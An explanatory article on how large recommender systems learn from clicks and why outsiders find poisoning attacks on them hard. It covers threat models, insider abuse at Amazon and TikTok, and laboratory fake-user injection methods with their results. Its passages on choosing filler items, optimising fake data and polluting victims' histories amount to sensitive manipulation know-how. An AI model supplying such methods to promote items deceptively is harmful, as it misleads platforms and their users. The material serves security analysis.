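# Why attacks on the training and ranking of large deployed recommender systems are hard to mount

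## How a large recommender learns from behaviour and decides what to show

A recommender system is software that picks from a large catalogue the few items a particular person is likely to want next. An item can be a video, song, product or advertisement. Such systems produce YouTube's home page, the feed of a short-video app and the row of similar products in an online shop. They learn mostly from interactions, meaning clicks, views, likes and purchases, which serve as evidence of people's tastes.

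This reliance on behaviour lets outsiders try to influence recommendations. Almost anyone can open an account and click on things, and a seller or uploader gains when more people see their item. Whether an outsider can succeed on a service with hundreds of millions of users depends on how the service turns clicks into recommendations.

### The path of one click

When a woman watches forty seconds of a one-minute tent review on a short-video app, the app logs the view. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with about 400 million daily users, describes its model's input in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). For each recent view, the model receives the video, its author, tags and length, the time of the view, how long the video played, and whether the viewer liked it, forwarded it, commented or pressed "dislike".

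The company then drops accidental taps and apparently fraudulent activity from the log and turns the remaining records into training examples. A typical example pairs a person's history up to some moment with the item she chose next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise that item's score slightly.

Views do not all count equally in training. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube uses a hand-built reward for each click to choose which clicks to train on. Kuaishou discards the half of its viewing sessions with the shortest play time before one phase of training. In a later phase, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the system compares each play time with the same user's earlier plays of videos of similar length. Views in the top quarter on this measure count as +1, a "dislike" counts as −1, and everything else counts as zero, so a fake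 account that clicked on a video without watching it would contribute nothing to that phase.

When the woman next opens the app, the system assembles a feed for her. Candidate generation cuts the catalogue to a short list, the ranking stage scores and orders that list, and a final step, often called re-ranking, adds variety and applies the company's policies. Kuaishou's engineers found that without a filter after the model, the share of recycled clips from viral content farms rose significantly. The app shows her the result, and when she watches something, the system adds a new record to the log.

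People can only click on what the system shows them, so the log mostly reflects the earlier system's choices. Kuaishou's engineers say this is why a model trained only on past views cannot do much better than the system that produced those views. The log has no evidence in favour of an item that nobody has seen, whether it is a good new video or one an attacker wants to promote.

### Why the work happens in stages

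At its busiest, Kuaishou handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has to answer each within half a second. If the catalogue held one billion videos, scoring all of them for every request would take 400 trillion evaluations a second. If a fast first pass leaves 500 videos per request, the slower model has to make only 200 million evaluations a second, a two-millionth as many.

*RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-standing compromise in which the broad search has to stay coarse and use little computation on each item. Later stages look at fewer items, so they can use more information about the user, the item and the moment. YouTube puts a pre-ranking model between candidate generation and ranking. Several candidate generators can run side by side, each filling a quota in a shared pool.

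Later stages can choose only from the items that earlier stages pass on, which *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (2026) describes as one of the main weaknesses of the design. This also makes attacks harder, because an item must get through every stage to be shown to a user, and each stage may use a different model with a different objective.

### Embeddings and the dot product

Many candidate generators rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users or items. Training adjusts the numbers until users and items that go together in people's behaviour have embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

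Take three videos: a camping-stove review S = (3, 1), a tent review T = (2, 1) and a piano lesson P = (−1, 3). The dot product of two embeddings multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

- S · T = 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7
- S · P = 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0
- T · P = 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1

The tent review is a strong candidate for someone who has just watched the stove review, and the piano lesson is not. Users can have embeddings in the same space. A viewer at (2, 0) has a dot product of 6 with the stove review, 4 with the tent review and −2 with the piano lesson. The company can compute the item embeddings in advance and keep them in an index that finds large dot products quickly, so the method needs little enough computation for a first pass. *Billion-scale Commodity Embedding for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains that candidate generation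 at the shopping site Taobao used dot products between items.

Training sets these numbers from what people watch. Suppose that thousands of accounts start watching the tent review straight after the piano lesson. Training moves the two embeddings closer together, and the tent review might end up at (1, 2). Its dot product with the piano lesson rises from 1 to 5, while its dot product with the stove review falls from 7 to 5. The system then starts showing the tent review to people who watch the piano lesson. The same would happen if the thousands of accounts were fake.

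A new item has no interactions from which the system can learn its embedding. This is the cold-start problem. Designers usually address it by using side information such as brand or category, or the item's own text and images.

### Measuring whether an item gets through

Researchers who study attacks usually measure success by the hit ratio at k (HR@k), the share of genuine users whose top k recommendations include the target item. The target is the item that the attacker wants people to see more often or, in some attacks, less often. Suppose five genuine users each receive two recommendations, and the target, the tent review, appears in one of the five lists. HR@2 is then 1/5, or 20%. If an attack puts the review in three of the lists, HR@2 rises by 40 percentage points to 60%.

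The hit ratio, the share of users whose lists include the target item, can change greatly depending on which users are counted. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests laboratory attacks only on histories that end with a chosen popular item. On a service with a million users, 10,000 might have just watched such an item. If the target appears in 40% of their lists and no one else's, 4,000 people see it, and the hit ratio over all users is 0.4%. Small percentages can still be worth having on a large service, since 0.1% of 400 million daily users is 400,000 people.

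The stage of the pipeline where the measurement is made also matters. An item in the top ten of a candidate list may never reach a user's screen, because ranking and re-ranking can still drop it.

The same calculation measures ordinary recommendation quality when the item is the one the user actually chose next. He and colleagues report that the ten videos proposed by their best-trained YouTube model included that next video in about 28% of test cases, from a catalogue of billions.

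### Periodic and continuous training

Under periodic retraining, engineers train a new model on a window of the log, test it and swap it in for the old one. Interactions after the cut-off don't affect the model until the next run. AlignPoison follows this pattern in its experiments, adding fake histories to the data, retraining once and measuring the result.

Large services now also train continuously. YouTube's PLUM model trains on a mix of new and older viewing data, at about 250 million examples a day. The older model that He and colleagues compare it with takes in several billion a day. Kuaishou trains on its live stream of views, and its servers load new weights around the clock. Yang and colleagues recorded up to 107 of these updates a minute, counting updates to individual servers across a cluster, not new versions of the model. The company's advertising system also indexes items in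 real time, according to *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026). Training can be quick even where it is not continuous. The model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page typically trains within hours, according to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026).

Because the model trains continuously, an attacker's fake views may start to influence it soon after they enter the log, but genuine views keep arriving and can counteract that influence just as quickly.

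### Generative recommenders and semantic IDs

In 2025 and 2026 several large companies described generative recommenders that they use in production. A generative recommender produces an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a large language model produces a sentence, instead of scoring items from a list it receives. The identifier, called a semantic ID, is a short code that the company derives from the item's content.

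Kuaishou builds its codes in three rounds. One model condenses a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into an embedding. A clustering program then sorts all the embeddings into a fixed number of groups, 8,192 in one of the company's tests, and the number of the nearest group centre becomes the first part of the code. The program subtracts that centre from the embedding and clusters what remains to get the second part, then does the same again for the third. In symbols, with r₁ as the original embedding:

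sₗ = the index k of the centre cₖ nearest to rₗ, and rₗ₊₁ = rₗ − c for the centre chosen

If a first-round centre is at (2.5, 1), the stove and tent reviews get the same first number. Their remainders, (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), can then fall into different groups in the second round. Related items therefore have codes that start the same and differ towards the end. Three rounds of 8,192 groups allow about 550 billion codes, far more than there are videos, so a model can produce a code that belongs to no video. He et al. put the rate of such errors at YouTube below 5%.

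Behaviour shapes the codes too. Both companies train the underlying embeddings so that videos which the same people watch end up with similar ones. When He and colleagues removed this ingredient in a test, the share of cases with the right video among ten proposals fell from 14.4% to 12.6%. (The test used a simplified model, hence the lower figures.)

To recommend an item, the model takes the user's history as input and estimates a probability for each possible first number of the item's code, then for each later number given the ones before it. The probability of a whole code is the product of these probabilities. Beam search keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step, and Kuaishou keeps 512. If the search discards an item's first number, it cannot recover that item, however high its later numbers would have scored.

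*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented Kuaishou's version as a single model to replace the whole cascade of stages, and reported 1.6% more watch time. By mid-2025 the system handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main video feeds and all of them in its local-services business. On its own, the generative model roughly matched the old cascade on time spent in the app. Time spent rose by 0.54% and 1.24% in Kuaishou's two apps after engineers added a second model to select among the generated videos, so the system still had a ranking stage.

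Elsewhere, recommenders still work in stages. YouTube uses PLUM to generate candidates, which other models then rank. At Kwai Brazil, one of Kuaishou's services abroad, generated candidates supply 57% of what people see, but they too pass through ranking and re-ranking, according to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026). In November 2026 the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Kuaishou was expanding its use of a new re-ranking model, GoalRank, in its short-video recommendations (*快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026)). Netflix's ranker scores a large candidate set in one pass of a language model because step-by-step generation would add delay, according to *GenRec* (2026).

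Semantic IDs are more widely used than generative recommendation. Google, Kuaishou and Meta all use them as inputs to ordinary ranking models (*IDs That Mean Something*, 2026). On YouTube's home page, they have replaced the separate embedding for each video. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that overall results were unchanged, but click-through measures for fresh videos improved by 0.6% to 1.1%. The model can apply what it has learned about other videos to a new one with a similar semantic ID.

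Recommenders do not always favour new items. When Kuaishou sent all the requests of a small test group to OneRec-V2, views of cold-start videos fell by 44.7% in its main app and 36.7% in its lighter one. An attacker targeting a newly uploaded video would therefore face very different odds under OneRec-V2 and the system it replaced in the test.

### Where outsiders' actions enter

Outsiders have no ordinary way to edit a company's code or its model weights. What they can supply is behaviour, item listings and accounts.

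A user's behaviour can affect recommendations in several ways. A view can become a training example and so change what the model recommends to other people. It can also influence which videos are treated as similar when the company builds its semantic IDs. This effect is slow at YouTube, where a version of the IDs lasts from months to years, according to Li and colleagues. The view is also added to the viewer's own history, which the model uses at the next request. In PLUM, this history covers roughly the last 100 watches. The change to the history takes effect immediately, but only for that account.

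A recommender can use a video's listing before anyone has watched the video. The uploader chooses the title, description, cover image and spoken words, all of which can feed into the video's embedding or code and can also go directly into the language model. For example, half of the examples in one phase of PLUM's training come from a collection of video information that includes titles, descriptions, automatic captions and channel names.

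An account links a user's actions into a history, and Kuaishou's model also uses the user's identifier, age and gender. An attacker with an account can see the recommendations that passed the final stage for that account, but not the candidates rejected along the way or other users' feeds.

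## What counts as an attack and what access it needs

An attack on a recommender is a deliberate attempt to change what the system shows, either by giving the operator false evidence or by using access in a way the operator has not authorised. Someone who runs a thousand accounts posing as separate viewers is giving false evidence, while a support worker who takes money to bring back a banned product is misusing access. Supplying behaviour, listings or accounts does not in itself make someone an attacker, because honest users and sellers supply them too.

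How hard an attack is depends on who attempts it. Security researchers use a threat model to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, and what the attacker can observe and change.

### The five parts of a threat model

An attacker may aim to promote an item, demote one, or make recommendations worse in general. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes promotion and demotion mostly to individual sellers, and general damage to competitors of the platform. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes that some attackers combine these aims.

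An attacker also chooses whether to target one person, a group or everyone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, criticise earlier attacks for promoting an item to all users, which wastes effort because most items appeal only to some people. They also point out that some users are harder to reach than others. A fifth fake account might greatly raise the chance that one person sees the item but barely change it for another, depending on how similar the item is to what each already likes.

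Studies differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box study, the attacker has both the users' interactions and the model's parameters. Gray-box studies usually hide the parameters but still give the attacker the interactions, and some add the model's recommendation lists. The uplift study describes its setting as stricter and more practical, because the attacker sees the interactions of only some real users and nothing of the model. Even that attacker can read viewing records that a video app doesn't publish.

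Write access, meaning what the attacker can change, is separate from knowledge. The usual mathematical description of data poisoning makes the difference clear. Let D be the genuine data, F the fake data and θ the model's parameters:

- Training: θ*(F) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D + F)
- Attack: F* = the F that maximises A(θ*(F)), using at most N fake users

The first line describes the company's ordinary training, where L measures the model's errors. In the second line, A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal, for example by the target item's hit ratio, and N is the budget. Anyone with an account can add to F, but finding the best F is much harder because the attacker has to work out what model each possible F would produce, which requires D, L and the model's structure. Someone who clicks on a tent review therefore adds to the training data of a very large model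 but can't calculate the effect. Researchers train a surrogate model to estimate it, which helps only to the extent that the surrogate resembles the real model.

An attacker has to see how an attack changed an item's ranking to learn from failure. One who sees the item move from fortieth to fifteenth place knows to continue. If the only evidence is that sales haven't risen, the attacker can't tell whether the fake clicks were too few, the company removed them, or the item is unattractive.

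An attacker's budget includes accounts, labour and the risk of punishment as well as cash. Most commercial attackers lose money if the attack costs more than the extra sales bring in, which limits their budget.

### Four attackers compared

The five parts are very different for a small seller, a firm that sells promotion, a state running an influence campaign and an employee of the platform.

| | Small seller | Paid promotion firm | State campaign | Employee |
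|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sell more of one product, or hurt a rival's | Promote whatever clients pay for | Spread or bury messages among a chosen public | Favour their own, a friend's or a briber's items |
| Knowledge | Own sales and public pages | The same, plus experience from many clients | Similar to the firm's, unless the state can compel the platform's owner | Internal documents and records |
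| Can change | Own listing and a few accounts' clicks | Many accounts' clicks and clients' listings | Many accounts and its own posts | Whatever the job allows, such as suspensions or manual promotion |
| Can observe | Own sales and own feed | Many feeds and clients' sales | Many feeds and public view counts | Often the direct result of the action |
| Budget | Less than the expected extra profit | Clients' fees | Large, with no need for profit | Little money, but a risk of dismissal or prison |

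Small sellers on Amazon, for example, can see little of its data. Amazon shows sellers some information about their own products, including revenue over time, but not other sellers' private figures or reviewers' contact details. The Justice Department described these limits in its indictment in *United States v. Rosenberg* (2020), a bribery case against consultants to Amazon sellers.

A promotion firm can change far more than a small seller can, but it does not know much more about the model. Over many campaigns, it may notice which kinds of item tend to rise in the rankings, but that knowledge lasts only until the platform changes the system. A state can keep paying for a campaign that shows no measurable return, so cost alone may not stop it.

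### Four ways to interfere

Data poisoning changes the model that everyone uses. Its most common form is fake-user injection, in which the attacker controls accounts that generate false clicks. For example, fake viewers might click on both a tent review and a piano lesson so that the model links them. Wang, Yu and colleagues also describe model poisoning, in which the attacker sends false parameter updates instead of false data. This works where users' devices do part of the training. Outsiders cannot send such updates to a company that trains centrally on its own logs.

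An attacker can pollute one person's history without changing the shared model. The attacker makes the victim's account record views she never chose, for instance through a web page that sends hidden requests from her browser, as researchers did on live services in 2013. The false views count toward her recommendations from her next request, and the size of the service doesn't protect her. If the model uses her last 100 watches, ten false ones make up a tenth of that history whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. But the attacker has to reach each victim separately.

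An attacker who changes an item's listing needs no fake users. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe attacks that make small changes to a product's image, and others that add, remove or replace words in its text. Sellers also improve their listings for honest reasons, for example by using a sharper photograph of a tent, which gives the system better evidence about it. Altering the image so that the model mistakes the tent for something more popular is an attack, because the evidence is false.

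Insiders can change the outcome directly, without needing to influence the model's training. They can suspend a rival, restore a banned item or push a video into people's feeds.

### Hard cases

For outsiders, the deciding feature of an attack is deception, not a fake identity, a breach of the platform's rules or harm to others. A fake identity is only one way to deceive, since people can also do so under their own names. Breaking the rules is too broad a test, because Amazon's rules also forbid selling used goods as new, which cheats the buyer but need not affect recommendations. Harm is also too broad, because any product that rises in the rankings pushes another down, even when it rises because people like it.

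A fan who likes a new song and plays it forty times in a day from one account has not attacked the recommender, because the operator's records are true. The operator may still count only some of the plays or ban repeated streaming. If the same fan runs twenty accounts, the records show twenty listeners where there is only one, and the fake identities make it an attack.

If a seller quietly asks thirty friends to click on her tent as a favour, the system counts their clicks as signs of interest. This is deceptive, so it counts as an attack, though a weak one, even with no fake identities involved. If the friends had clicked because they might want a tent, the seller would only have been advertising by word of mouth. Amazon applies a similar standard to reviews. According to the Justice Department's indictment, sellers may not pose as purchasers or offer gifts in return for favourable reviews.

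Advertising bought from the platform is not an attack, even when it pushes better products off the screen, because the operator knows that the seller paid for the space and people choose whether to click. Paying an outside firm to produce clicks is an attack, because the operator will mistake those clicks for independent interest.

Open coordination is the hardest case to classify. Suppose thousands of listeners publicly agree to add a little-known singer's song to their playlists. They use their own accounts, but their choices no longer reflect independent taste, and the model cannot detect this. The people who run the service can read the announcement and decide whether to discount the playlists, so nobody has deceived them. Under this definition the campaign is not an attack, though it would be one if the group hid its agreement. Open and hidden campaigns put the same data into training,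 so existing studies of open collective action can still help show how many people it takes to change what a recommender suggests.

Employees need a separate test, because an insider may use a real identity and a working tool without giving the system any false information. The test is whether the employer has authorised that use of the tool.

### Bribes paid to Amazon employees

The clearest record of insider access comes from a prosecution in Seattle. In September 2020, a grand jury indicted six consultants to independent sellers on Amazon. According to the Justice Department's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), they had paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors since 2017. Amazon (2020) supported the investigation.

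Some of the bribes bought confidential information from inside Amazon. The indictment describes terabytes of stolen files, including the formulas behind Amazon's search engine, its ranking of product reviews and its "buy box", which names the default seller on a product page. The files also included Amazon's criteria for suspending sellers and its private notes on hundreds of accounts. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, reported that the consultants' clients used the stolen review-ranking rules to order fake reviews designed to lift their products above competitors' in search results.

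In return for other bribes, insiders reinstated products that Amazon had suspended, including dietary supplements with safety complaints and household electronics flagged as flammable. The reinstated products and sellers later made more than $100 million in sales. That is a thousand times the minimum figure for the bribes, although it is revenue rather than profit, and not all of it went to those who paid. Insiders also suspended rivals' accounts and helped consultants replace rivals' product pictures with offensive images.

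The insiders did not need senior jobs. One defendant, Nishad Kunju, had been a seller-support associate in Hyderabad, India. That post let him download internal procedures and data about sellers, impose suspensions and reverse some of them. After Amazon dismissed him in 2018 he became a consultant and bribed former colleagues. Another defendant, Ephraim Rosenberg, paid one employee in Seattle more than $18,000 for confidential information, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023). (The IRS, the US tax agency, investigated the case with the FBI.)

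The court had sentenced all five US-based defendants by September 2023 (IRS, *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced*, 2023).

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rohit Kadimisetty | 10 months in prison and a $50,000 fine (February 2022) |
| Hadis Nuhanovic | 20 months in prison, $100,000 forfeited and $160,453 in restitution for taxes (February 2023) |
| Ephraim Rosenberg | Two years' probation, including a year of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine (July 2023) |
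| Joseph Nilsen | 18 months in prison, a $20,000 fine and $44,178 in restitution for taxes (September 2023) |
| Kristen Leccese | Two years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $4,000 fine (September 2023) |
| Nishad Kunju | A fugitive who had not appeared in court to answer the charges as of September 2023 |

Rosenberg avoided prison partly because investigators found no evidence that he had attacked other sellers. The defendants who did so generally received heavier sentences.

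The case is good evidence that secrecy matters, since people took serious risks to get around it, but it is weaker evidence about recommendation models. The stolen formulas governed search, reviews and default sellers, and the prosecutors' summary of what the bribes bought includes no change to a model's code or parameters. To calculate the best fake data, an attacker would also need to know what millions of customers have clicked on, which a formula does not reveal.

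### Videos that TikTok staff promote by hand

Amazon's insiders broke their employer's rules, but TikTok gave its employees a tool for promoting chosen videos, a practice the company calls heating. The journalist Emily Baker-White revealed it in *Forbes* in January 2023, citing internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. A spokesperson then confirmed the practice, according to FOX 5 New York's *TikTok admits employees bypass algorithm to promote some videos*.

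The technology news site Futurism quotes one of those documents, which defines heating as pushing a video into people's feeds until it reaches a certain number of views. According to the document, heated videos account for about 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok's spokesperson gave a figure of about 0.002%, but that was a share of videos, not views, so both may be right. If the two figures cover the same period and countries, which is uncertain, the average heated video received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video, which few outside attackers could hope to match.

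Staff had official reasons for heating videos, such as attracting influencers and promoting relevant videos that the algorithm had missed. Viewers saw no label, which may have misled them, but this was not an attack on the recommender because the operator had approved the promotion. Some employees also heated their own accounts and their spouses', according to Tubefilter (2023), which cited the *Forbes* article. This was an attack because they used the same tool without a legitimate purpose.

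TikTok said only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve heating there. The documents and interviews suggested that more people had access, including ByteDance staff and contractors. In March 2023, a congressional committee asked whether employees of Chinese companies had heated content for users abroad. According to the radio station KVNU, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, replied that "local teams in various countries" approved it. The reporting did not describe a crime. Kirsten Martin, a professor of technology ethics at Notre Dame, told FOX 5 that TikTok was breaking no law but should tell users when it had promoted a video.

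The heating tool later became part of a dispute about whether a state could use a platform's owner as its insider. A law of April 2024 required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or lose the services that keep the app available there. Defending the law in court, the Justice Department (2024) argued that China could covertly manipulate TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which was based in China, to change what Americans saw. Its lawyers cited heating as a reason to think the danger was more than theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion* (2024).

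A federal appeals court rejected TikTok's challenge to the law in December 2024 (D.C. Circuit, 2024), and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence of China forcing TikTok to manipulate content in the United States. But it said that TikTok and ByteDance had acted on Chinese demands to censor content elsewhere, and the appeals judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction. The evidence that staff could promote videos by hand is strong, but state use of that access on American users remains a prediction.

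### The argument about outsiders

An employee who can give a video a set number of views has no need to influence a model. Outsiders do, and the case for thinking that they will usually fail on a large service has four premises:

1. The company hides its model and data, so outsiders cannot work out which fake interactions would have the most effect.
2. The service has so many genuine users and items that the fake data an attacker can afford is a tiny share of the total.
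3. Fraud filters remove much of the fake data before training.
4. Later ranking stages can drop an item that gets through, and the attacker sees too little of the result to correct a failed attempt.

If all four are true, the obstacles compound. Suppose a promotion firm controls 100,000 accounts on a service with 100 million genuine users. If filters remove 90% of the firm's accounts, 10,000 remain, and the poisoning ratio is 0.01%. The firm then has to choose what those accounts click on without seeing the model, and the target item still has to rank high enough to be shown.

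Each premise can also fail without the others. If a bribed employee reveals a formula, the company loses some secrecy but keeps its fraud filters. A misleading product image needs no fake accounts, so filters that detect fake accounts won't catch it. A seller who would be happy with fifty more sales a month can succeed with a change too small for most users to notice.

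## How laboratory attacks design fake users

A fake user who clicks only on one tent does little to make the model recommend the tent to anyone in particular. The account also has to interact with other items, so that the model links the tent with people who like those items. Researchers call these items fillers, and much of the research on fake-user injection is about how to choose them.

### Recipes from the 2000s

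The earliest attacks used simple rules that did not depend on how the recommender worked. In the random attack, which Shyong Lam and John Riedl described in 2004, each fake user gives the target the top rating and rates a few filler items picked at random. The attacker draws the filler ratings from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as all the ratings on the site.

The average attack differs only in that it draws each filler's rating from its own curve. If customers give a lantern 4.6 stars on average and a stove 2.9, the fake users rate them about the same, so they resemble more of the genuine customers. The bandwagon attack includes some popular items among the fillers, because many people have rated them. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, tested a version in which a tenth of the fillers had very high average ratings and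 the rest were chosen at random.

An outsider could try these recipes on any shop that displays its ratings, but the results vary greatly with the data. Fang and colleagues used them to promote items with five ratings or fewer. On MovieLens 100K, which has 100,000 film ratings by 943 people, 47 fake users failed to get the films into anyone's top ten. On a set of ratings of Amazon's online videos by 5,073 people, 51 fake users put the target in the top ten for about 3% of people. The researchers suspected that the Amazon data was easier to attack because it was sparser. The average Amazon video had between four and five ratings, while the average MovieLens film had 59.

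### The two-level problem

Later researchers used a computer to search for the best fillers, with one optimisation nested inside another. The goal is to find the fake data F that maximise A(θ*(F)), where θ*(F) is again the parameters learned by training on both the genuine data D and F, and A measures how well those parameters serve the attacker. In *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) represent D as a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the user has interacted with the item. F is the same kind of table for the fake users.

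The hit ratio is the obvious choice for A, but it is a poor guide during a search. If a change to F lifts the tent from fortieth to fifteenth place in someone's list, HR@10 stays the same, so the program gets no sign that the change helped. Tang and colleagues use a smoother measure:

A = the sum, over all genuine users u, of log( exp(r(u,t)) / Σᵢ exp(r(u,i)) )

Here r(u,i) is the model's predicted score for user u and item i, t is the target, and the sum in the denominator runs over all items. The fraction is the target's share of the total. Suppose the model scores a stove at 2, a lantern at 1 and the tent at 0 for some user. The tent's share is 1 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 9%. If fake data raise the tent's score to 2, its share becomes 42%. Any rise in the tent's score increases A, even when the tent is far from the top ten.

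### Why the search is expensive

In principle, an attacker could try every possible table F, train a model on each and keep the best. Tang and colleagues ran their main tests on Gowalla, a set of check-ins by about 13,100 people at 14,000 places, to which they added 131 fake users. Each fake user either visits or doesn't visit each place, so there are 1.8 million yes-or-no choices and 2 to the power of 1.8 million possible tables.

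Researchers therefore improve F gradually:

1. Start with a first guess at F.
2. Train a surrogate model on D and F together.
3. Calculate how a small change to each entry of F would affect A.
4. Move every entry in the direction that raises A, and turn the results back into ones and zeros.
5. Return to step 2.

In a small test, Tang and colleagues ran 50 rounds of this with 100 training steps in each. An attacker who did the same with a copy of a large company's model would pay for a full training run in every round. Huang, Mu and colleagues warn in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) that the direct method may need thousands of rounds for each fake user, and consider it impractical for large recommenders.

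Step 3 is the hardest, because fake clicks affect genuine users' recommendations mainly by changing the parameters. The rate at which A changes with F has two parts:

dA/dF = ∂A/∂F + (∂A/∂θ*) × (∂θ*/∂F)

The first part is the effect of F on the predictions when the parameters stay fixed. It is zero in many embedding models, because they compute a genuine user's scores from the embeddings alone. The second part is the effect of F on the trained parameters, multiplied by the parameters' effect on A. Tang and colleagues found that earlier optimised attacks had left out this second part, which weakened them.

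To compute the second part exactly, a program has to store the parameters from every training step and work backwards through them all. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would need 400 terabytes.

### Shortcuts

The simplest shortcut is to work backwards through only the last few steps. On an artificial dataset with 900 genuine and 100 fake users, Tang and colleagues got the target into the top ten for 56.8% of users when they worked back through all the steps, and for 36.8% when they worked back through only the last 5%.

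Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, replaced much of the retraining with algebra. They attacked a matrix-factorisation recommender, which gives each user and item an embedding and adjusts them until the dot products match the known ratings. The researchers worked out how far a fake rating moves an item's embedding if everyone else's embeddings stay where they are:

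change in yᵢ per unit of fake rating = (λI + Σ xᵤxᵤᵀ + zzᵀ)⁻¹ z

In this formula, yᵢ is the item's embedding and z is the fake user's. The sum covers the embeddings xᵤ of the genuine users who rated the item. The constant λ keeps embeddings from growing too large, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If every user's embedding were the number 1 and λ were negligible, the formula would reduce to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of genuine raters. A fake rating would then move an item with nine genuine ratings by 0.1 and an item with 999 by 0.001.

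The same study uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example disappeared, without training the model again:

change in prediction ≈ (1/n) × pᵀ H⁻¹ q

Here n is the number of ratings, and q is the gradient of the error on the rating in question, which describes how that error changes as the parameters change. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, which describes how quickly the error over all the data grows as the parameters move away from their trained values. p describes how the prediction changes as the parameters change. Fang, Gong and Liu used this estimate to find the 400 genuine users with the most influence on the target's predicted scores, then designed fake users to move the target up those 400 users' lists.

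Focusing on influential people made little difference compared with taking account of everybody. In a test on Yelp reviews with 0.5% fake users, the attack reached 22.6% of users when it focused on the 400 influential people, 23.0% when it took account of everybody, and 16.5% when it focused on 400 random people. In the nine other tests without a filter for fake users, focusing on the influential 400 worked slightly better than taking account of everybody.

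Huang and colleagues attack a neural network through a surrogate. They train a copy of the network on the real data, then continue training it with an extra term that rewards a high position for the target item, so that the copy resembles a recommender that an attack has already corrupted. They use the items this copy would recommend to a new fake user as that user's fillers. They reason that a model's predictions resemble its training data, so the behaviour that the corrupted copy predicts should help to corrupt the real network. Each time they use a filler, they lower its chance of being chosen again, which links the target to a wider range of items.

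### Results from 2018 to 2021

In the best-known result from this period, Fang and colleagues in 2018 increased an item's hit ratio by a factor of about 580 with 1% fake users. They used the Amazon video ratings and attacked a recommender based on random walks, which treats the ratings as a network linking users to items. For each person, the recommender simulates a walk that starts from her, moves to an item she has rated, then to another user who rated it, and so on, with a 30% chance of returning to her at each step. It recommends the items the walk reaches most often. A fake user who has rated both a popular stove and the tent adds a path from one to the other.

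The attacker in this test knew every rating, the type of recommender and its settings. The program added 51 fake users one at a time and picked ten filler items for each. It optimised only the choice of fillers and drew their ratings the same way as the older average attack.

The 580-fold increase was a rise in hit ratio from 0.01% to 5.76%, or about 290 of 5,073 people, for videos with five ratings or fewer. Because the starting figure is rounded and equals about half a person, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 380 to 1,150. The same attack raised the hit ratio of randomly chosen videos from 0.19% to 6.25%, which is a smaller increase (33-fold) but more people. On MovieLens, the attack raised the hit ratio of unpopular films from zero to 0.42%, or four people, although the relative increase is infinite.

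Much of the 580-fold increase did not depend on optimisation either. The average attack, with the same number of fake users and no knowledge of the model, reached 3.23%, more than 300 times the starting figure. To simulate an attacker who doesn't know the model, the researchers then tried fake users designed for the random-walk recommender on a matrix-factorisation recommender. With 1% fake users and randomly chosen targets, the optimised attack reached 41.6% of people and the random attack 41.4%. On this dataset, knowing all the ratings but not the model gave the attacker almost no advantage over picking fillers at random.

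The 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues worked well with even fewer fake users. The Yelp dataset had 11,534 users, and the attacker again knew all the ratings, the type of model and its settings. Adding 58 fake users (0.5%) raised the average hit ratio of ten randomly chosen businesses from 0.15% to 22.6%, or about 2,600 users. With 0.3% fake users, it rose to 6.4%. On Amazon's digital music ratings, which came from 8,844 users, 0.5% fake users raised the hit ratio from 0.17% to 15.2%. The attack still worked when the attacker knew the type of model but saw only some of the ratings and had to guess the length of the embeddings. Seeing fewer ratings weakened the attack, but guessing the wrong length made little difference.

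Other datasets were much harder to attack. Huang and colleagues tested their attack on a larger MovieLens dataset, with a million ratings by 6,040 people. Adding 302 fake users, 5% of the number of real ones, produced a hit ratio of 0.99% for randomly chosen films, or about 60 people. That was about 1.2 times the hit ratio of the best earlier attack. The hit ratio fell slightly, to 0.92%, when the attacker knew only 30% of the ratings. On data from the music site Last.fm, the same proportion of fake users made unpopular artists appear in about 53 times as many people's recommendations. This took only 35 fake users, because the dataset had just 701 real users after the researchers removed users and artists with few interactions.

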